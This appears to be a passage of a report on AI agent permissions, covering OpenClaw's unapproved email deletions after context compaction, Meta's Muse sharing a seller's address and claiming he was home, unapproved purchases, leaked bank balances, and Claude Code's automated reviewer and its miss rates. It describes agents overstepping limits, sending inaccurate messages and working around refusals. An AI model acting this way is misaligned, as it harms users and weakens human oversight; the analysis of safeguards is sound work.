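The most specific account comes from the agent, which wrote to Yue afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Archiving an email only removes it from the inbox, and Gmail, the service named in the agent's commands, normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Yue could therefore probably have recovered most of the emails, but it isn't clear whether she did. The agent's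 count may also be wrong, just as Magentic-UI's log was wrong about the garlic puffs.

### How compaction can drop an instruction

Yue's explanation was context compaction. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the user's instructions, the conversation and every email the agent reads. When it is nearly full, OpenClaw summarises the older messages, and the agent continues from the summary and the most recent messages. The full conversation stays on disk, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, but the model no longer sees all of it.

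A summary of Yue's session might have read, "The user is cleaning up a large inbox. Old newsletters and promotions can go. 140 messages checked so far." This describes the task fairly well, but it omits the instruction to wait and presents a request for suggestions as a job to finish.

Yue wasn't certain that this was the whole cause. She had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent replied that it remembered her rule, but she had just repeated the rule in her question, so its reply doesn't establish the cause.

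Later experiments make her explanation plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent running on a small open model a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message such as "continue" prompted it to carry on, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

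The problem occurs in other models too. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models, and none broke a rule it could still see. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. They broke arbitrary rules, such as a $100 spending limit, most often. A model may refuse to disclose someone's social security number even without a rule against it, but it can't infer a family's spending limit.

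Stronger models also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave leading models from early 2026 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with programmers, summaries lost instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to find out what it was building, but the rules may exist only in the conversation. Likewise, OpenClaw could list Yue's emails again, but the instruction to wait for her was not in the inbox.

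### Keeping the rule outside the conversation

After the deletions, the agent wrote that it had added a "hard rule" to MEMORY.md to show the plan, get approval, and then act. Tom's Hardware considers this a useful safeguard because the file survives compaction. The rule should help if OpenClaw returns all of it to the model's context each time. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry in the conversation, but not at all when it was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the program preserved.

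Wang and colleagues had a second, small model copy each of the user's constraints onto a separate list, which the program added back after every compaction. The list kept over 90% of constraints, whereas ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. But the model can still violate a constraint after it is added back. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

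A rule is safer when software enforces it and can block a command regardless of the model's output. OpenClaw already had approvals that work this way in February, since release notes from that week list fixes to them. But according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands on the owner's computer still run without a prompt by default. An owner can choose a "cautious" setting, under which OpenClaw runs only listed commands and asks about the rest. If it can't reach anyone, it refuses the command.

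Even this setting could fail to protect an inbox. Yue's agent searched her mail with a command-line program called gog, which may be able to trash messages as well as find them. An owner who lists the program by name allows everything it can do. To allow only searches, the owner has to write a pattern for the permitted commands, which is a lot to ask of someone who wanted help with newsletters. It would be simpler to give the agent a login that can read email but can't move or delete it. The agent could still make suggestions, and a misunderstanding would produce only a bad list of them.

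Other agents, including Meta's Muse, also enforce rules outside the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a rule that forbids a tool blocks it in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

### A trial inbox that was too small

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Those weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the fault.

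Suppose an email averages 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent compacts its context at 100,000 tokens. A toy inbox of 50 emails takes up 25,000 tokens, so the agent never compacts. A real inbox of 5,000 emails takes up 2.5 million, so the agent has to compact about 25 times to read it all. Another hundred successful runs on the toy inbox would not test what happens when the agent first compacts its context.

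Even when compaction does take place, length affects how many constraints the summary keeps. Wang and colleagues found that in one set of conversations, the same kind of summary kept up to about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens but well under half at 100,000.

A trial should therefore use as much email as the real job. The owner could copy the inbox to a spare account, or give the agent a read-only login to the real one and look for attempts to delete. Most owners don't know when compaction starts, so makers should fill the context themselves and check whether the agent still waits for approval. Owners can test the stop command more easily. If Yue had typed "STOP OPENCLAW" during a harmless task, she would have found that it didn't work.

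### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw had a stop command, but the software recognised it only if it was the whole message. According to PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox*, sending "stop" by itself would have ended the task, but Yue never did. Her messages went to the model as ordinary conversation, so they would work only if the model, which was already doing the wrong thing, obeyed them.

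The developers responded within about two days. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 added "do not do that", "stop openclaw", "please stop" and similar phrases in several languages as stop commands. It also made the software accept "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" with its exclamation marks. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three orders that Yue typed.

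The software still looks for exact phrases, and "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list. By default, OpenClaw passes such a message to the model when the model next chooses a step. Exact matching lets the agent keep working when someone writes "Stop the gardening newsletter". But restarting the cleanup after a mistaken stop takes a minute, while missing a real one can lose hundreds of emails, so the software should lean towards stopping. OpenClaw has an optional setting that does this by ending the current task whenever a new message arrives. *Panic Stop* describes another remedy in GoClaw, a similar agent that also accepts "stop stop stop", which is closer to what a frightened person types.

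Even if OpenClaw recognises the stop phrase, a process the agent has started in the background may keep running. OpenClaw's instructions tell the user to ask the agent to kill it, which again relies on the model. Shutting down the whole program takes a command on the computer where it runs, according to the how-to site All Things How. An owner who is at work and hasn't set up remote access would have to go home to enter it.

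A dependable stop control would be a button on the phone that makes a separate program block the agent's tools and end its processes without going through the model. The law already requires some products to have a stop function. The owner can also withdraw the agent's login at the email service, which cuts off its access to the mail even if the Mac mini doesn't respond.

### Rate limits and undo

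Yue was watching, and she objected within a minute of asking what was going on. The agent was still too fast for her. The damage before an effective stop is roughly

emails moved = emails per minute × minutes until the agent stops

A better stop control shortens the time an agent keeps trashing emails, and a rate limit slows it down. One command in Yue's screenshots searched for up to 20 emails at a time. An agent that trashed 20 emails every five seconds would trash 240 a minute from an inbox of 10,000.

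| Limit | Emails trashed if the owner stops it after 5 minutes | Emails trashed if the owner sleeps for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| 10 a minute | 50 | 4,800 |
| 10 a minute, and a pause for approval after 100 | 50 | 100 |

A rate limit helps an owner who is watching but only delays the loss for one who is asleep, so consumer agents also need a limit on the total number of emails they delete. But if the agent paused after every hundred emails, the owner would have to approve a full cleanup a hundred times and would soon stop reading the lists. The limit could rise once the owner has checked the first few batches. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.2.24 mention no cap on bulk deletions. The software also has to enforce these limits, because a model that has lost the instruction to wait can also lose an instruction to go slowly.

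An undo option reduces the harm of each mistake, so the agent needs to ask less often. If restoring a batch takes the owner two minutes, a wrong deletion costs about $0.67 at $20 an hour. Using the earlier figures of $0.17 to read a request and a 50% chance that the owner catches a mistake, asking first is worthwhile only if more than half of the batches are wrong. If the deletion were permanent and the batch worth $200, asking would be worthwhile if more than about one batch in 600 were wrong, the same threshold as for the grocery order.

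This calculation holds only if the owner notices the mistake while undo still works. If the agent trashes a receipt in February and the owner first looks for it in May, the 30 days will have passed. The owner also has to know what the agent moved. Yue's agent archived some emails and trashed others, and without a record, the archived ones would be hard to tell apart from messages she had archived herself. The software should label every email the agent moves with the date and the task, so the owner can find and restore them all with one search. It should also prevent the agent from emptying the trash.

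## Meta's Muse and standing permissions

Summer Yue's order to OpenClaw existed only as a sentence in a conversation, so the agent could lose it. On 8 September 2026, her employer, Meta, released Muse, an agent that checks permissions in separate software. Muse is meant for people with no technical experience. It sends emails, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates prices, and it keeps working after its user closes the app. The basic version is free, and it quickly became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store.

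### How Muse and Sentinel divide the work

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a sealed-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. A second program, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it.

Suppose a user asks Muse to find a plumber, and Muse tries to email a local firm. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel then checks whether an existing policy authorises the email. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Sentinel either allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. With ChatGPT agent, the model taking the action also decided whether to ask the user first. If Muse misreads "find a plumber" as "hire a plumber", Sentinel still checks the email before it is sent.

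The user chooses which services Muse can reach and what it may do there. Read access to an email account lets Muse look through the messages, while write access also lets it send messages. According to Axios, the user can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. For example, the user could let Muse write to plumbers about the boiler until Friday. The user can withdraw a permission at any time.

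Meta executives told Axios that they designed Muse with approval fatigue in mind. It is therefore supposed to ask before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something, and to go ahead with less risky ones the user has already authorised.

Muse can use passwords and payment cards without seeing them. Mathrubhumi reports that the system works with surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real details. For purchases, the payment service Link creates a card number that works only once. A web page with hidden instructions can't make Muse reveal a password, because Muse never has it, but Muse can still misuse an account that the password opens.

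According to the AI company Vellum, Sentinel also removes a Muse process's automatic permissions when the process takes in untrusted web content or other people's data, and the user then has to approve its outside actions. This should make prompt injection harder, though Mathrubhumi reports that such attacks occasionally got past the guardrails in pre-launch tests.

Finally, Muse shows a record of everything it has done and plans to do. The plans are more useful for preventing harm because the user can still cancel them. But the user has to open and read the record, and people testing Magentic-UI found its log long and repetitive.

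### Matt Robb's keyboard

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, tried Muse in late September by letting it sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted an offer, sent Robb's home address and arranged a pickup for the same evening. The buyer came to the house and sent a photo of the entrance. Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb didn't know anyone was coming, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

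The buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a bad rating. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* adds that Muse then apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened. The two men later sorted it out, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

The day after Robb's post, Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was not yet clear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb went through the records with Meta's staff and found that he had let Muse message Marketplace buyers. Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included his pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer.

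Meta said its review had found no breach of the privacy settings. It also promised to make the permission prompt clearer, according to Mint.

Meta and Robb can both be right. Sentinel probably found a permission to send Marketplace messages and let each one through, as it was built to do. That permission covered every buyer and had no end date. It applied equally to confirming that an item had a USB cable and to inviting a buyer to the seller's home that night.

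A clearer prompt would have helped Robb see what he was allowing, for example by showing a sample reply with his address filled in. But he would still have had to choose between approving every reply and approving none, when he wanted Muse to chat with buyers and leave the decision to sell to him. The prompt apparently did not offer the narrower limits that Axios describes.

Better wording also wouldn't have prevented the message at the door. Muse presumably had no way to check what it told the buyer about whether Robb was at home. Robb has suggested labelling such replies "Sent By Muse" so that buyers know a program wrote them. A buyer who sees the label might ask for the seller's own confirmation before travelling.

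Meta's earlier guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Robb's Muse had all three, since it read messages from strangers, knew his address and could reply. Meta wrote the rule to guard against prompt injection, but the buyer doesn't seem to have attempted any and just asked for the address. Vellum's description suggests that reading a stranger's message should have made Muse ask before replying, so either Marketplace messages didn't count as untrusted or "Allow Always" took precedence.

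Muse made a different kind of mistake with another item Robb was selling, when it failed to follow a correct instruction. It indicated to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. Sentinel could have caught this if the minimum had been part of the permission, because comparing two prices takes little judgement.

Robb's records at least showed what he had allowed. In another dispute, the columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse was watching notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. Meta replied that Muse could do this only if the user had turned on both a Messages connection in Muse and Apple's "Full Disk Access" setting. Aten said he hadn't turned on either. Apple announced new controls in October, citing agents that access mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding that they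 do.

### A swimsuit, a dinner and a bank balance

After returning a swimsuit, Annica Benning asked an agent from the start-up Instinct to suggest alternatives from the same shop. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she got an email confirming that she had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order. She told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that Instinct asks for approval when it charges a credit card, but that this purchase used store credit.

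The approval step should have applied to any purchase, including one made with store credit, which is still her money. It apparently depended on how she paid instead, so gift cards, loyalty points and free trials that turn into subscriptions could also bypass it.

Instinct also booked Benning a restaurant table on an evening when she had other plans, although it had information about those plans. The restaurant charged $50 a head for no-shows, so she had the agent cancel and ask for the fee to be waived, and the restaurant agreed. Making a reservation costs nothing at the time, so a check on payments wouldn't have flagged the booking. Benning says the agent works perfectly 90% of the time, which would mean about three failures a month at one errand a day.

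Muse also reserved a non-refundable Airbnb stay for a Meta employee without permission, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart. Meta says Muse checks with the user before a purchase, so either the check failed or an earlier permission seemed to cover the booking.

Shane Mac, a chief executive in Nashville, used two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. One, "Personal CFO", had read-only access to his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was connected to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. In the autumn, an employee warned Mac that his agent had posted a picture of his finances to a team chat. The post showed his checking and savings balances, the cost of work on a house and his car insurance payments. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac said it had handled an ambiguous instruction badly.

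Whether read-only access to a bank account is safe depends on what else the agent is connected to, because an agent can repeat what it reads anywhere it can write. People often treat read-only access as the safe option, and Mac's agent couldn't move any money. The balances still reached his colleagues, even though he had tried to keep the bank account apart from the other connections by using separate agents.

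### Permission by type, harm by content

In each of these cases, the permission or the approval step applied to a type of action. The harm came from something else.

| Case | What the permission or check covered | What made the action harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Robb's keyboard | Messages to Marketplace buyers | They gave his address, accepted an offer and said he was home |
| Benning's swimsuit | Credit card charges | The shop took store credit |
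| Benning's dinner | Restaurant bookings | She was busy that evening |
| Mac's bank balances | Reading his accounts | His employees saw the result |

Makers have good reason to sort actions by type, because software can easily distinguish a message from a payment and a person can understand "send messages" at a glance. But one type can include both trivial and serious actions. A parent who lets Muse text other parents about a birthday party is probably thinking of messages about the start time, but the same permission covers a text about another child's medical condition.

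The rule for approvals from the first section shows what this costs. Suppose a sale involves 100 messages. In 95 of them, the agent answers ordinary questions. It gets 1% of these wrong, and each mistake does $1 of harm. In the other five, it agrees a price, gives out the address or arranges a meeting. It gets 5% of these wrong, and each mistake does $200 of harm. These numbers are invented. As before, reading a request costs about $0.17, and the user catches half of the mistakes.

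| What the agent asks about | Cost of asking | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All 100 messages | $16.67 | $25.48 | $8.81 |
| All 100 messages, if the user catches only 10% | $16.67 | $5.10 | −$11.57 |
| The five serious messages | $0.83 | $25.00 | $24.17 |

Asking about only the five serious messages gives almost all the protection with a twentieth of the effort. Asking about everything is worthwhile only while the user keeps reading carefully, and few people would still be doing so by the eightieth message about a keyboard. If the catch rate falls to 10%, "Allow Always" is the better of Robb's two options, which helps explain why a sensible person would choose it.

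The calculation assumes that the software can pick out the five serious messages. It can easily search for an address, but acceptance of an offer is harder to detect because, to the buyer, "Sure, that works" is as binding as a signed contract.

### Visa's test of shopping agents

A shopper who gives an agent standing permission to buy also relies on it to choose well. On 5 November 2026, the payment company Visa published results for 22 AI models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks. The models failed 42.8% of the runs.

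In one task, a customer wants a television. They mention a brand that a relative recommended and a membership they hold, but not their budget, the video format they need for family films, or that they play games. The model has to find these things out in conversation, then buy a suitable set, or nothing if none fits. Visa also fails a model that picks a suitable product without uncovering every requirement, to rule out lucky guesses.

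The models still made a purchase in 54% of the failed runs, which is about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck. In the other failed runs, the models bought nothing, so the customer lost time but no money.

Finding out what the customer wanted made a large difference to the pass rate. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs on average, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The five most expensive models to run passed 67.1%, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. The best passed 37 of their 45 attempts (82.2%).

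Each model tried each task three times, and in only 34.2% of cases did it succeed on all three attempts. If every run had the same independent 57.2% chance of success, the figure would be about 19%, so some models must have handled certain tasks fairly reliably. But the results also imply that about 40% of the successful runs came from a model that failed the same task on another attempt. A shopper who tries an agent once, likes the television and then chooses "always" may have seen a success that the agent can't reliably repeat.

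Visa sells payment services for shopping agents, so it gains if people believe that agents' purchases need extra safeguards, though it also wants people to use agents. The tasks in Visa's test are deliberately vague, and an agent reordering the usual washing powder should do much better. The test also stops before checkout, so it doesn't cover mistakes with delivery addresses or double payments.

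*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), a study from the online retailer Shopee, offers similar evidence. It gave seven models 662 tasks based on real Amazon products. Some of the shopper's requirements were in the request, some were in a profile the agent had to look up, and some came out only if the agent asked the right question. The best model completed 57.1% of the tasks, and the models met hidden requirements less often than visible ones.

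At Visa's rate of bad purchases, asking before buying is clearly worthwhile. If the user catches half of the bad purchases and each request costs $0.17, asking pays for itself whenever a mistake would cost more than about $1.50, and return postage alone usually costs more than that. The user will often catch more than half, because seeing the wrong television can remind them what they need. But a user who doesn't know that the family films need a particular format won't notice that a television doesn't support it, however carefully they read the request.

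### The final purchase at Amazon, Google and OpenAI

The large companies disagree about who should complete a purchase. The table below uses Infostart's account of the first three services and Meta's description of Muse.

| Service | What the user decides beforehand | Who completes the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Alexa for Shopping | A product and a target price | The software, when the price is reached |
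| Google's Universal Cart | Which products to watch | The user |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet | What to look for | The software, after the user approves |
| Meta's Muse | What to look for | The software, after the user approves |

Amazon's arrangement is a narrow standing permission. The user has already picked the product, so the software only has to compare two prices. But the user's situation can still change. Someone who sets a target price for a tent in May may have borrowed one by July, and the price can fall the day after the camping trip.

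Google's cart watches prices and stock at several shops but waits for the user before buying. This avoids unwanted purchases, but a four-hour discount on a kettle can end while the user is asleep. OpenAI's approval step has the same drawback. Missing a discount usually costs less than buying the wrong thing, so waiting is a reasonable default for anything expensive or hard to return.

Standing permission is riskier when it covers a whole category. Fortune (2026) reports that at an event in June, Visa's product chief Jack Forestell described a customer asking ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. ChatGPT would choose a pair and buy it. The price limit caps the loss but doesn't ensure that the headphones fit over glasses or work with the customer's phone. Models failed to uncover these kinds of requirements in Visa's test.

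A retailer's own agent may also have different priorities from the customer's. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, consumer protection expert Lindsay Owens points out that people who shop with Walmart's agent, Sparky, fill baskets almost 40% larger than those of people who browse normally. This doesn't prove that Sparky causes the difference, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it. Even so, customers should set a spending limit before giving such an agent permission to buy.

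A shop can refuse to deal with an agent even if the user has authorized it. According to Infostart, Amazon blocked Muse from buying on its site because Meta hadn't notified it and Muse doesn't identify itself as a bot. Amazon calls this a privacy and security risk. Amazon also earned more than $68 billion last year from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages. The restaurant booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user who tells Muse to book a table there could lose their account, and wouldn't learn of that risk from a permission prompt that mentions only "restaurant bookings".

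Most people are still cautious about letting AI spend their money. In a survey by the American National Retail Federation, only 6% of those who use AI for shopping let it buy things, and 45% said nothing would persuade them to. Visa (2026) found that 23% of American consumers trusted AI to handle payments. Their caution is sensible, since a lawyer interviewed by CBS News expects the user to bear the loss when an agent overspends.

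### Narrower permissions

A better standing permission for Robb's sale might have read, "Until the keyboard is sold, or until Sunday, Muse may answer questions about it. Muse must ask before accepting an offer, giving out the address or arranging a pickup." This takes a few seconds longer to read than "Allow Always", but Muse would then have contacted Robb only when a decision was needed.

**Spending caps** should apply to each purchase and to the total. A parent who lets a shopping agent pay for any order under $150 has set no limit on the number of orders. One mistaken order a day would cost up to $4,500 in 30 days. A monthly cap of $400 would stop the agent on the third day if each order cost nearly $150. A cap also has to count everything the user can lose, including store credit, cancellation fees and subscription renewals. A payment card can enforce a limit even when the agent's software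 fails, but it doesn't cover store credit, so the software needs a limit too.

A permission to send financial summaries only to **named recipients**, in this case Mac and his accountant, would have kept Mac's bank balances out of his company's chat, however the agent interpreted the instruction. The software must identify recipients by account, because names are ambiguous. Grok Bot mixed up two chat groups with similar names. When Shalini Dinesh, in Austin, used Muse to organise her son's birthday party, it merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. She found the mistake by checking the list.

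A Marketplace seller can't name the recipients in advance because the buyers are strangers. Robb would have needed a limit on what Muse could tell them. The software could have kept his address out of the message template and released it only after he agreed to a particular pickup.

**Expiry dates** keep a permission from lasting longer than its purpose requires. A permission to sell a keyboard should end when the keyboard sells, and a permission to read bank statements for a tax return should end when the user files the return. Otherwise the user has to remember old permissions to withdraw them. Renewing ten permissions a month at 30 seconds each takes five minutes, which is tolerable if each request shows what the agent has done with the permission. But an expiry date only prevents further access. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent with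 access to a credit card takes in the card's transaction history within seconds, and that the user can't take this information back.

An agent with standing permission should ask again when the stakes change. Permission to book hotels shouldn't cover the first non-refundable room, even if it costs less than the others. The agent should also ask when a booking clashes with the calendar, when it is about to share a private detail with someone new, or when a free trial is about to start charging. Software can check a refund policy or a calendar fairly reliably. Recognising that a friendly chat has turned into a sale takes more judgement, so the agent will sometimes ask too late or not at all.

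In Robb's case, the request could have been, "A buyer has made an offer for the keyboard and wants to collect it this evening. Do you accept, and will you be home to hand it over? If you say yes, I'll send him your address." The question about being home matters because only Robb knew the answer.

Robb might not have seen the message for hours. In the meantime Muse could have told the buyer, "I'll confirm the price and time later today." The buyer might have lost patience and bought another keyboard, but he wouldn't have made a wasted trip to Robb's door.

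## Claude's move from user approval to automated review

Robb chose "Allow Always" when his only other option was to approve Muse's replies one at a time. Programmers using Anthropic's Claude Code faced the same choice far more often. The agent originally asked before it wrote to any file or ran any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A command is a line of text that makes the computer do something, such as delete a folder. A programmer could face hundreds of permission requests a day.

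In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews Claude's actions, much as Sentinel does for Muse. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. Automated review is already the default in the newer version of the side panel in Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in the user's own web browser, so the change also affects people who have never written a program.

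### What the reviewer judges

The reviewer checks only riskier actions, such as running commands, contacting websites and changing files outside the project Claude is working on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude may read files and edit the project without any check, because programmers keep a history of their files and can undo a bad edit.

For each of these actions, the reviewer has to work out what it would do and whether the user authorised it. If Claude writes and runs a small program that deletes files, the reviewer should judge the deletion, even if the program has a harmless name. The reviewer blocks actions that destroy data or send it to outsiders, weaken security, rely on unknown sources, or interfere with other people's work. It also interprets permission narrowly, so it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to make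 a repair.

The automated reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages and files Claude has read. Claude therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. A separate filter scans what Claude reads and warns Claude about suspicious text.

The review has two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and in a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff it stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the first one stopped, which cut the false alarms to 0.4%. But of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could be from about 9% to 30%.

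In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a programmer's approval of one action did not extend to the next similar one. A reviewer could easily misread Robb's "Allow Always" in the same way.

### What happens after a block

Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At the rates above, the reviewer would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones. If it sent all 48 to the user, five out of six alerts would be false, and the user would soon start ignoring them. Claude Code instead reports each block to Claude, which usually finds another way to do the job or asks the user, so a false alarm normally leads to one more attempt.

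After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If it is running in the background with no user to ask, it stops. It also refuses an action when the reviewer returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's documentation. These defaults are sensible, but the user gets control back when the session is already going badly, without having followed the steps that led there, which is the position Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to avoid.

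Letting the agent look for another way also risks letting it work around a refusal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software professionals about their permission decisions and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. It eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a parent who stops an agent from emailing the school about a child's illness probably doesn't want it to use the school's web form instead.

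### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission requests. Most requests are for routine, safe commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans that Claude presents before starting a large job, 39% of which users reject. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people can reject a plan when they would prefer a different one, but they usually have no such preference about a command. It does show that the same users are willing to say no when they have an opinion about what they are asked to approve.

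Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had made the rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. For these users, automated review adds a check where they had removed one, and auto mode suspends their broadest rules while it is on.

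In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

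Salerno and colleagues conclude that a record of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline and shouldn't be treated as a preference. If an agent offers to stop asking because its user has said yes twenty times, it may be turning careless approvals into a standing permission.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To measure how many dangerous actions people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on programming tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the request had no consequences because the command never ran.

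The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where a second check was needed. The lower rate is based on six catches, too few to be sure of the size of the gap.

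The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue probably explains much of the decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who click fastest. The early figure matters more than the decline, because it means testers who had barely started still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Reducing the number of requests would not by itself make people good at blocking them.

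### When asking is still worthwhile

The next table uses the study's catch rates in the rule for when to ask. As in the grocery example, it assumes $200 of harm and a cost of $0.17 to read a request.

| Who answers the request | Mistakes caught | Asking pays if more than this share is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parent in the grocery example | 50% | 1 in 600 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 1 in 204 |
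| Average tester | 13.6% | 1 in 163 |
| Tester after 50 requests | 5% | 1 in 60 |
| Average tester, in addition to the reviewer | 0.6% | 1 in 7 |

Once an automated reviewer is in place, asking the user to approve every action makes sense only for an agent so bad that nobody would use it. But the result changes when the harm is very large. For a mistake that costs $200,000, the last threshold becomes about one in 6,800. Anthropic still recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves.

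The table is based on people spending 30 seconds on each request. Someone who clicks after three seconds spends a tenth of that time, so by this rule even careless approval can be worth having. But the table leaves out delays and the fatigue each request adds.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Anthropic benefits from fewer interruptions. It reports that auto-mode users in organisations complete about 25% more proposed code changes, and people who can leave an agent working for hours have more reason to pay for it. But a disaster caused by auto mode would also hurt the company. Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to approve everything, but he notes the 11% that it missed and wants more independent confirmation.

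The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A programmer about to delete two years of their own work might check the request more carefully. Testers who know they are being evaluated might also look harder than usual, which would make 13.6% too high. The experiment measured only missed dangers, so a person or program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The reviewer's 89% is impressive mainly because it also seldom stops harmless actions, a finding that comes from a separate test on Anthropic's staff.

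Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model, rather than a person, graded the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to a mode. Auto mode was still optional for most people, so those who chose it may have been more experienced or given it safer tasks.

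The published percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they also can't show which mode causes less harm overall without the number of sessions flagged in each mode. In a hypothetical case with 10,000 sessions of each kind, the safety systems might flag 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. The published percentages would then mean about 6 seriously harmful manual sessions and 7 automatic ones.

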